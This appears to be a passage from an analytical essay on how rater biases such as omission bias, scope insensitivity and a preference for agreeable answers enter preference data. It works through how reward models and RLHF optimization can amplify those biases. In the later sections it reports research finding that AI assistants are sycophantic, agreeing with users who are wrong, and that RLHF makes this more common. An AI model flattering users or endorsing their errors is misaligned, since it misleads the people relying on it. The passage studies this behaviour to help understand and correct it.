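Studies have found something similar when human lives are at stake. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to evaluate programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued saving these lives more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seem to have responded partly to the share of the camp that would be saved, which is easier to judge than the importance of 4,500 lives.

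### What side-by-side choices hide

Seeing two answers together, as most raters do, usually reduces scope insensitivity. Kogut and Ritov tested this in *The Singularity Effect of Identified Victims in Separate and Joint Evaluations* (2005). People who considered one appeal at a time offered more to help a single identified person than to help a group of eight, but when they had to choose between the two, they tended to choose the group. Seeing both options makes the difference in numbers obvious, and almost anyone can recognize it without knowing what a life is worth.

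Side-by-side choices help less when the larger number comes with a disadvantage. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, asked people to choose between saving 225 lives out of 300 and saving 230 out of 920. The second option saves five more people, but 25% of those at risk instead of 75%. Both the number and the percentage influenced people's choices. Most participants agreed on reflection that the number of lives should decide, so those who had chosen the higher percentage had often gone against a principle they accepted.

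People can rank numbers of lives correctly and still undervalue large ones. Suppose everyone values saving N lives at the square root of N. Saving 100 people is then worth 10, and saving 10,000 is worth 100. Raters choosing between these two options would all pick the larger rescue, so their labels would match those of people who value each life equally.

Suppose the same raters must choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 5% chance of saving 10,000. The gamble saves 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 people on average, five times as many. But these raters value saving 10,000 people at 100 and saving 100 people at 10, so the gamble is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 to them, and they all choose the certain rescue.

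In general, raters of this kind choose a chance p of saving N people over saving n people for certain only if

p × √N > √n, or p > √(n/N)

Someone who wanted to save as many people as possible on average would choose a chance p of saving N people over saving n people for certain whenever p > n/N. With 100 and 10,000 lives, that means any chance above 1%, but the raters require a chance above 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, they choose the option that saves fewer people on average.

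The same thing can happen without any gamble, if someone scores projects separately and adds the scores.

| Options | Total value to the raters | Lives saved on average | Raters' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lives, or 10,000 lives | 10, or 100 | 100, or 10,000 | 10,000 lives |
| 100 lives for certain, or a 5% chance of 10,000 | 10, or 5 | 100, or 500 | 100 lives |
| Twenty projects that save 100 each, or one that saves 10,000 | 200, or 100 | 2,000, or 10,000 | Twenty projects |

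The first row shows no sign of the bias, but the other two do. A developer who wants to know whether raters undervalue large numbers would need to ask them to trade a larger rescue off against something else, because only a trade-off can show how much more they value the larger number. Asking them to rank rescues by size would not reveal this.

The answer can still be ambiguous, because a person who counts every life equally might choose to save 100 people for certain to avoid a 95% chance of saving nobody. A researcher could separate this caution from undercounting lives by removing the gamble and asking how much more money each rater would spend to save 10,000 people than to save 100.

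The square root is only an illustration, and real responses can be flatter. Under a square-root rule, offers in the bird survey would have risen tenfold, from $80 to $800, but they rose by only 10%. In Bartels's problem, 230 lives would be worth only 1% more than 225 under the same rule, so the percentage of lives saved could easily decide which option people prefer.

Almost everyone is scope insensitive when judging one number at a time, at least in the weak sense that their valuations rise much less than the number does. Probably only a minority are in simple rankings, because few people knowingly choose the smaller of two otherwise equal rescues. It is less certain how many are when they face a trade-off. The experiments establish that percentages and vivid details can compete with the number of lives in people's judgments, but not that most people would give up a large number of lives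 for them.

Asking people to choose between two options can make a weak leaning more visible. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban tested whether people think it is worse to do wrong as a means to an end than as a foreseen side effect. When participants rated how wrong each act was, the difference appeared for seven of 12 offences in one experiment and eight in another. When they had to say which act was worse, it appeared for all 12. A person who feels only slightly more uneasy about one act may give both the same rating, but a forced choice does not allow a tie.

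Labels can therefore understate or exaggerate a bias, depending on how else the two answers differ. If one answer would obviously save many more people, most raters choose it, and the labels show little of their bias. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a slight reluctance to cause harm can decide nearly every label.

### A more varied crowd

Most participants in these experiments were American students or online workers, so a wider range of raters might share the biases less. The best evidence for this comes from *Mayan Morality* (2010), in which Abarbanell and Hauser presented moral dilemmas to people in a rural Mayan farming community in Mexico, in their own language, Tseltal. Like people in industrial societies, the villagers thought it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. Follow-up questions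 indicated that they understood the dilemmas and saw actions as playing a greater part in causing the harm.

Omission bias is therefore not a fixed feature of human judgment, but recruiting more widely may not remove it from a dataset. A comparison group of more educated, less rural Mayans did show the bias, and people who label data online probably resemble that group more than the villagers. Adding raters who lack the bias would also just dilute it. If 80% of raters have an average bias of −10 and the other 20% have none, the average across all raters is −8. The bias would disappear only if enough raters leaned towards action to balance the rest.

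Differences between industrial societies look smaller. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the distinction between direct and indirect harm, which Baron and Ritov consider the main source of omission bias. In one scenario, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower that patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. The result is the same, but only the first method targets the patient directly. In another, a zookeeper can save most of the animals from a parasite by poisoning five species, or by poisoning the parasite in a way that also wipes out five species.

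The researchers put these questions to 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Both groups leaned towards calling the direct method worse, by 0.41 to 0.55 standard deviations in Hong Kong and 0.24 to 0.36 in the United States. The Hong Kong students showed the effect even though they were taking a course that covered such biases.

The reported averages and spreads also let us calculate how many people leaned each way. In the liver scenario, about 39% of the Hong Kong students thought the direct method was worse, 7% thought the indirect one was, and the rest saw no difference. Among the Americans, the figures were about 30% and 15%. In the zoo scenario, they were 52% and 20% in Hong Kong, and 43% and 17% in the United States. Participants in both places leaned the same way on average, but at most about half shared that leaning, and a noticeable minority leaned the other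 way.

The largest cross-cultural comparison is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million choices from website visitors in 233 countries and territories, who decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Sparing the larger group was one of the strongest preferences worldwide, although it was stronger in more individualistic countries. People also preferred to let the car stay on course, but this preference was weak compared with the others. Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Still, the result fits the smaller experiments. When people see two outcomes side by side, most choose to save more lives, and a reluctance to intervene has only a modest influence.

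### A more expert crowd

In the best-known trolley case, most professional philosophers would intervene, as would most people in most other groups, although many philosophers have spent years thinking about the distinctions involved and might seem to be ideal raters for moral questions. In a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 63% of philosophers favoured turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, while 13% opposed it. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question has no clear answer.

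Philosophers seem to be swayed by influences they would consider irrelevant, despite their expertise. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral scenarios in different orders, including some pairs that contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed everyone else's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

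A second study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), included a version of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem. The wording influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other academics. Asking them to pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the issue.

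These studies measured how easily philosophers' answers change, not how many philosophers have omission bias, and their results may not hold for every kind of expert. Bartels found that people who scored higher on a measure of rational thinking relied less on percentages when choosing between groups of lives. A developer might therefore reduce scope insensitivity by selecting raters who score high on that measure, though the finding is about thinking style, not professional training.

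The effects of order and wording are also easier to deal with than omission bias. If every rater sees the scenarios in the same order, that order biases all their answers in the same direction. A developer can turn much of this shared bias into noise by randomizing the order. Randomizing doesn't reduce the reluctance to cause harm, because giving the vaccine is an action in every version.

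## What preference datasets record

The experiments on omission bias and scope insensitivity asked people about vaccines, trolley problems and saving birds. Raters for preference datasets compare two answers from an AI system, which usually differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in any moral advice. A bias that is clear in a psychologist's questionnaire could therefore be weak or absent in preference labels.

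### How developers collect and check labels

Developers often hire raters through companies that specialise in data collection, and they rarely collect many labels for the same item. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual method assumes one label per pair of answers is enough. In an experiment for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues collected three judgments per pair and kept the majority choice. Datasets about disagreement can have far more labels per item. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked the same 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

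To keep out careless work, developers can mix in test questions whose answers they set in advance, repeat some items, and compare raters with one another. They may then drop raters who fail the test questions or disagree with the others too often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits because raters' standards drift over time.

Agreement between raters is a good measure of noise but a poor measure of shared bias. Suppose a share p of raters chooses the better of two answers. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose the better answer or both choose the worse one, so

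chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Raters who choose the better answer | Chance that two raters agree | Majority of a large group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | Right |
| 70% | 58% | Right |
| 50% | 50% | Could go either way |
| 30% | 58% | Wrong |
| 10% | 82% | Wrong |

Random noise moves the share of raters who choose the better answer towards 50%, which lowers agreement. A shared bias also lowers agreement at first, because it leads some raters to choose the worse answer. But once most raters choose the worse answer, strengthening the bias raises agreement again. By this measure, a dataset in which 90% of raters make the same mistake looks as reliable as one in which 90% are right.

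When a dataset records ratings instead of choices, even a mild bias can make it look more reliable. Reliability is often measured as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between questions. Suppose the correct ratings vary across questions with a standard deviation of 10, and noise has a standard deviation of 20. Reliability is then 100/(100 + 400) = 0.20. If every rater also deducts 10 points on the same random half of the questions, the deduction counts as a real difference between questions. It adds 25 to the variance between them, which raises reliability to 125/525, or about 0.24.

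Removing raters who disagree can strengthen a shared bias. If 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer that withholds a vaccine, and the developer drops the other 30 for disagreeing with the majority, the share of rater pairs who agree rises from 58% to 100%. Screening raters with test questions can also strengthen the bias if the people who set the correct answers share it. Most test questions probably have obvious answers, though, so they remove inattentive raters without filtering by moral leaning.

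Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset in which crowdworkers judged which of two answers was better. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement would mean that about three-quarters of them preferred the more popular answer. The agreement rate does not measure whether that answer was better.

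Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose a bias either. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and, four times per person, secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. The raters noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One person, shown a rejected answer about how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer, praised it as "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors. The original choices may still have been sensible. But people who can justify a choice they never made can presumably also justify one that a bias produced, without mentioning the bias.

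Outsiders can't easily tell how much a leading assistant's training still depends on human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, another textbook, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. It reports that, as of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. Many teams avoid the expense of collecting human data by using AI feedback or existing reward models.

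Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that human biases probably affect raters' judgments and make it harder for a reward model to learn what people value. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, even as developers use more tasks with checkable answers. Neither source estimates what share of training uses human labels.

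### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether a label reflects a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of response, and find examples of each where the same person scored the same AI answer more than once:

- Non-attitudes: the rater has no view, but answers because the task requires it. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
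- Constructed preferences: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- Measurement artifacts: something went wrong with the task. One person gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's message.
- Genuine preferences: the label reflects the rater's values or tastes, though these may be unsettled. One person gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

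A genuine preference should stay the same when irrelevant details change. The researchers therefore propose checking whether a rater judges the same item similarly at different times, in different wordings and in a different order, and whether the rater's judgments of related items are consistent with each other.

The first check used PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to 21 language models, often about contentious topics, and scored the answers. The researchers started with 136 cases in which one person had scored very similar items at least 15 points apart. The question, answer and model were all identical in only 44 of these, so some of the score differences in the other cases may have been reasonable. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions apply only to labels that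 had already failed a consistency check. They also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable opinion about an item.

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the researchers looked for requests that meant the same thing in different words. They found three pairs, which gave 281 cases where the same person had rated both versions. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

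In four other pairs, the researchers judged one request to be clearly more harmful. Raters put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 8% of comparisons.

### Inconsistency that leans one way

If these contradictions were only noise, they would cancel out in a large average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms they did not. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

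inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This fits the earlier research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, in which differences between labels are often systematic rather than just noise.

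According to the abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

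To get a verdict on each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the request harmful if most scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The abstract's figure seems to combine these two comparisons, which total 28 changes, or 18.7% of the requests. Removing just the less consistent raters changed about 11%. Even that may be high for an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, which are easy to flip.

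The inconsistent raters may not be the ones making mistakes. PluriHarms contains both mild and dangerous requests on the same theme. A rater who sees no harm in a question about the warning signs of self-harm, but great harm in a request for methods, will have good reason to give widely spread scores within that theme. Someone who gives every request about self-harm a 90 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

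The finding is still a reason to doubt that unstable answers behave like noise, since people without a settled view may tend to give low harm ratings.

### Biases that pass the consistency tests

Consistency tests cannot detect a bias that a rater applies every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the tests, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

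Omission bias can pass these tests in the same way. A rater might take 10 points off any answer that recommends causing harm by acting, give the same score a month later and when the wording or order changes, and treat related cases alike. Under the fourfold scheme, this rater's labels would count as genuine preferences and go into training. Someone who accepts Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm may be content with that, while Baron would call the labels mistaken. The tests cannot settle this disagreement because they only compare a rater's labels with other labels from the same rater.

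A scope-insensitive rater would probably pass the PluriHarms consistency check too. When one request was clearly worse than another, the analysis counted a rater as consistent if they scored the worse one higher by up to 15 points. If one request had endangered 2,000 people and another 200,000, a rater who scored them 80 and 82 would have been consistent, while a rater who scored them 60 and 82 would have been "marginally inconsistent", despite responding more to the number of people at risk.

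Filtering out inconsistent raters could also make a bias more common among those who remain. Suppose 60% of raters have a steady omission bias and the other 40% judge by outcomes, but half of this second group answer inconsistently. Removing the inconsistent raters raises the biased share from 60% to 75%. If the biased raters were the inconsistent ones, filtering would lower their share instead. A developer would need to know which group was less consistent before relying on the filter.

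### Leanings in real preference data

Researchers have measured several biases directly in preference labels. The best known is a preference for answers that agree with the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, a behavior called sycophancy, and suggested that human preferences were partly responsible.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested that explanation on the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers that usually come from two different models. Community Alignment has raters from five countries and aims to capture a range of values. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table leaves out pairs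 in which both answers got the same score.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Some of this leaning is good judgment, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong. On moral claims that the grader classified as invalid, the more agreeable answer was still preferred more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points, and in HH-RLHF, by 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer was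 preferred more often, by 2.3 points. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 test examples, but these margins still depend on which moral claims it classified as invalid.

A leaning that changes this much between datasets does not look like a fixed feature of human judgment. More votes from Chatbot Arena will not remove it, but combining several sources may cancel part of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role may explain some of the difference. Chatbot Arena voters may pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment raters are asked to think about values.

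Raters also favor some styles over others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used software to find how paired answers differed in seven datasets, then measured how each difference affected an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question reduced that chance by 14 percentage points. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. HH-RLHF raters, by contrast, preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests.

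Raters in most datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although the average rater strongly disliked paragraphs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a preference for structure in 2,500 examples from a popular training collection. When only one of two answers used a format such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

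These figures are correlations, and a well-organised answer may also be better in other ways. To separate these effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. People chose the more flattering version only about half the time. Some of people's apparent preference for agreement in preference datasets may therefore come from other qualities that agreeable answers tend to have.

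Preference labels can also reflect an answer's length and confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that raters may prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fluent but wrong answers as a common source of error in preference data.

PluriHarms comes closest to measuring a moral leaning. Li and colleagues found that raters gave higher harm scores to requests involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children or self-harm, than to requests involving psychological or social harm. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and values explained about 2%. The second figure is low partly because the requests were chosen to vary so much. The lower scores for psychological and social harm could reflect a tendency to overlook abstract harms, which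 would be a bias, or a reasonable view that physical danger is worse.

### The missing test for moral biases

No published dataset or audit appears to have tested preference labels directly for omission bias or scope insensitivity. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, name scope insensitivity among the biases that may distort raters' choices, but they used simulated labels. They took questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and, in their main experiments, marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists risk aversion and a preference for views like one's own among the biases that may influence raters, but not omission bias or scope insensitivity. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measure omission bias in AI models' answers, not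 in raters' choices.

The design of preference datasets may be one reason for the gap. Movva and colleagues explain that a dataset can measure a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers recommend the vaccine, or both tell the parent to ask a doctor, the label contains no information about omission bias. Pairs usually come from sampling a model repeatedly, which mostly produces differences in style, tone and willingness to answer. Many datasets may contain little omission bias because few of their pairs offer a choice between acting and not acting.

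Researchers could adapt Lee and colleagues' method to raters. In one version of one of their scenarios, a friend will kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering, but only if asked. In the other version, the friend will kill it unless stopped. Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer should favour intervening in exactly one version.

A developer could show the two versions to separate groups of raters, each with one answer that advises stepping in and one that advises leaving things alone. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares who choose leaving things alone in the first and second versions. If both groups come from the same population, then on average

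q₁ + q₂ − 1 = (share who would leave things alone in both versions) − (share who would step in in both)

Suppose a dilemma has two versions, and inaction in one leads to the same outcome as action in the other. If all raters cared only about the outcome, the share choosing each outcome would be the same in both versions. If 65% chose inaction in one version and 55% in the other, the share choosing a given outcome would differ by 20 percentage points. With 400 raters per version, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points, so a fairly small study could detect a leaning toward inaction of that size. It would not show that the leaning was a mistake, since some raters may hold it on principle.

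The claim that these two biases enter preference data is still an inference from psychology. It has some support because many of the experiments recruited online workers, who probably resemble raters. But the subjects judged short stories with little else to consider, whereas a rater may choose the answer that withholds the vaccine because that answer is clearer or has a better list. The inference is strongest for pairs of answers that are otherwise evenly matched, and nobody has published how many such pairs a typical dataset contains.

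## How a reward model takes in a shared bias and optimization enlarges it

Suppose raters do lean against causing harm when they compare two answers about the vaccine. A reward model trained on their labels will learn this bias, and using that model to train an assistant can turn a moderate bias into almost uniform advice. Both steps follow from the standard formulas for reward models and RLHF.

### From raters' choices to scores

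Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links two answers' scores to the share of raters who prefer one of them:

share preferring answer 1 = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If they are equal, the predicted split is even. If one answer leads by 1, the prediction is that 73% of labelers will prefer it, and if it leads by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares match the labels as closely as possible.

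Now suppose each rater's impression of an answer is the sum of its target value t, a shared bias b and an individual error, and that the rater picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the individual errors have the distribution that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the share who prefer answer 1 is σ((t₁ + b₁) − (t₂ + b₂)). Each share corresponds to exactly one difference, so a reward model that matches the labels must satisfy

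r₁ − r₂ = (t₁ − t₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

The individual errors do not appear in this equation. They explain why raters split 73 to 27 instead of all choosing the better answer, but they favour neither answer. The bias drops out only if it is the same for both answers. If raters overrate confident writing and both answers are equally confident, b₁ equals b₂ and the bias does not affect what the reward model learns. Omission bias stays in the equation whenever one answer advises acting and the other advises against it.

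In the vaccine case, suppose the answer that advises vaccinating is better by 1.0 on this scale, but raters' shared reluctance to cause harm shifts their judgments by 1.5 towards the other answer. Only 37.8% of raters then choose the answer that advises vaccinating, compared with 73.1% if they had no bias. The fitted difference is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the reward model scores that answer lower than the other one.

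Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the 37.8% more precise. The 95% margin of error falls from about 9.5 percentage points with 100 independent labels to about 0.1 with a million.

Developers often check a reward model by testing whether it predicts labels that they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test also misses a bias if the same group of raters supplied the held-back labels. In the vaccine case, a reward model that has absorbed the bias predicts 62% of those labels correctly, while one that ranks the two answers by their target value predicts only 38%.

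### From scores to advice

The last stage of RLHF trains the assistant against these scores. If that training works perfectly, the result has a simple form:

trained odds = starting odds × e^(β × score difference)

The odds are the ratio of how often the assistant gives one answer to how often it gives the other. The optimization strength β is the inverse of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. The table shows how often an assistant that starts with even odds would advise the doctor to vaccinate after optimization.

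| Optimization strength | No bias | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

When the optimization strength β is 1, the assistant gives each answer as often as the raters choose it. Above 1, the assistant exaggerates the raters' split, because training raises their odds to the power β. For example, with a bias of 1.5, raters choose the vaccinating answer 38% of the time, but at β = 4 the assistant gives it only 12% of the time.

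Stronger optimization is not always harmful, however. A bias of 0.5 is smaller than the true difference of 1.0, so the vaccinating answer still scores higher and optimization increases its lead. If the bias were larger than the true difference, the wrong answer would score higher and optimization would increase its lead instead. The same condition applies in the jury theorem, where a bias does lasting damage only once it pushes most people to the wrong side.

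Random errors have a different effect from a shared bias, even when they change just as many labels. The bias of 1.5 changes about 35% of labels. If careless raters reversed the same share at random, 57% of the labels would still favour vaccinating. At optimization strength 4, the assistant would then advise it 75% of the time, instead of 12% under the shared bias. Noise shrinks the difference in scores, and a developer can partly make up for that by optimizing harder. But the shared bias reverses the difference, so optimizing harder makes the advice worse.

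For a single pair of answers, optimization makes the wrong choice more frequent, but the loss from each wrong choice is still 1.0. This is within the limit of 2e, which holds when no score is wrong by more than e. The loss can grow if the assistant can write new answers that exploit the bias more fully than any answer the raters saw.

The final advice can contain a bias from the starting model as well as one from the raters. An assistant that originally advised vaccinating only 1% of the time would do so about 36% of the time after training at strength 4, even with an unbiased reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model never gives one of the answers. No reward can then bring that answer back, because its probability is zero and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The paper calls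 this preference collapse and warns that it would make a model discard minority opinions.

### When training makes a behaviour more common

Real assistants can give many answers to a question, and answers that share the same advice differ in tone, length and quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this more general setting. The paper studies how training makes assistants agree with users who are wrong, but much of its theory applies to any measurable behaviour in an answer.

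Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The behaviour therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it have larger weights on average. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

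change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average both run over the answers that the starting model would give. If p is the share of those answers that show the behaviour, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average weight

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behaviour and m₀ the average weight of answers without it. In the vaccine case, let the behaviour be advising against the vaccine, and give that answer a score of 0.5 and the other a score of 0. At strength 4, the weights are 7.39 and 1, with an average of 4.19. The change is 0.25 × 6.39/4.19 = 0.38, so advice against the vaccine rises from 50% to 88%, as in the table.

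The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly divided and close to zero when it almost always gives the same advice. A small change during training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is unbiased, because even a biased reward model may cause little change when the starting model's advice rarely varies.

When optimization is weak, the weights are nearly proportional to the scores, and the condition reduces to comparing two averages. The behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that do not. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

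Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. To adapt one of their counterexamples to the vaccine, suppose every answer that advises against it scores 1. Of the answers that recommend it, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten explains the risks so well that it scores 3. Advice against the vaccine has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. If both kinds of advice start out equally likely, advice against the vaccine rises to 55% of answers at optimization strength 0.5 but falls below 1% at strength 4, because training has made the answers that score 3 far more common than any others. A developer who knows only the average gap cannot be sure which advice strong optimization will favor.

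### What in the labels creates the gap

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not, provide direct evidence about the gap. Shapira and colleagues therefore define their bias statistic on these pairs:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P/(1 − P))

Here P is the share of raters who prefer the answer with the behaviour. In the vaccine case, P is 62.2% and B is 0.5, which equals the difference in scores. B always equals that difference if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly. In that case, a positive B produces a positive mean reward gap, and weak optimization makes the behaviour more common.

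How often raters prefer a behaviour doesn't determine whether optimization will make it more common. Suppose 80% of the answers that advise against the vaccine are sensible, and each wins 70% of its comparisons with answers that recommend it. The other 20% are callous and win only 1%. Advice against the vaccine then wins 56% of mixed comparisons, but B is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60, or about −0.24, because the callous answers lose so heavily. Very weak optimization would make such advice slightly rarer. At strength 4, if both kinds of advice started out equally common, advice against the vaccine would rise to 96% of answers, because training would remove the callous answers and keep the sensible ones.

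Raters' preferences may also fail to fit any set of scores. They might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is about 0.32 but the fitted gap is about −0.07. They also prove that this reversal cannot happen when the model's errors are small enough:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the predicted shares on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.5, the shares lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the gap is at least 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. If they are off by 5 points, the guarantee disappears.

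### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training by having the assistant write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If the assistant gives each of the two vaccine answers half the time, best-of-4 with the biased reward model recommends the vaccine only when all four attempts do, which happens 1 time in 16. With an unbiased reward model, it would recommend the vaccine 15 times in 16.

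When there are many possible answers, best-of-N changes each answer's probability according to its rank. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and one at the 95th percentile becomes about seven times more likely. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its presence in an answer correlates positively with this multiplier. A larger N shifts more probability to the highest-ranked answers, much as a larger β does.

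### A test with agreeing and correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models, which other developers had trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

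For each question, the researchers had an AI model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward model gave the supportive answers a higher average score than the corrective ones. This share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so increasing model size within that range did not reduce the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant with "Are you sure?"

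The reward models favoured the correction on most questions. To test their prediction about direction, the researchers separated the questions by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different AI model. Selecting from more answers made agreement more common where the gap favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. They also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

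Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers. The prediction could still have failed, because the gap was measured on one model's answers and the selected answers came from another. The average gap could also have predicted the wrong direction among the highest-scoring answers.

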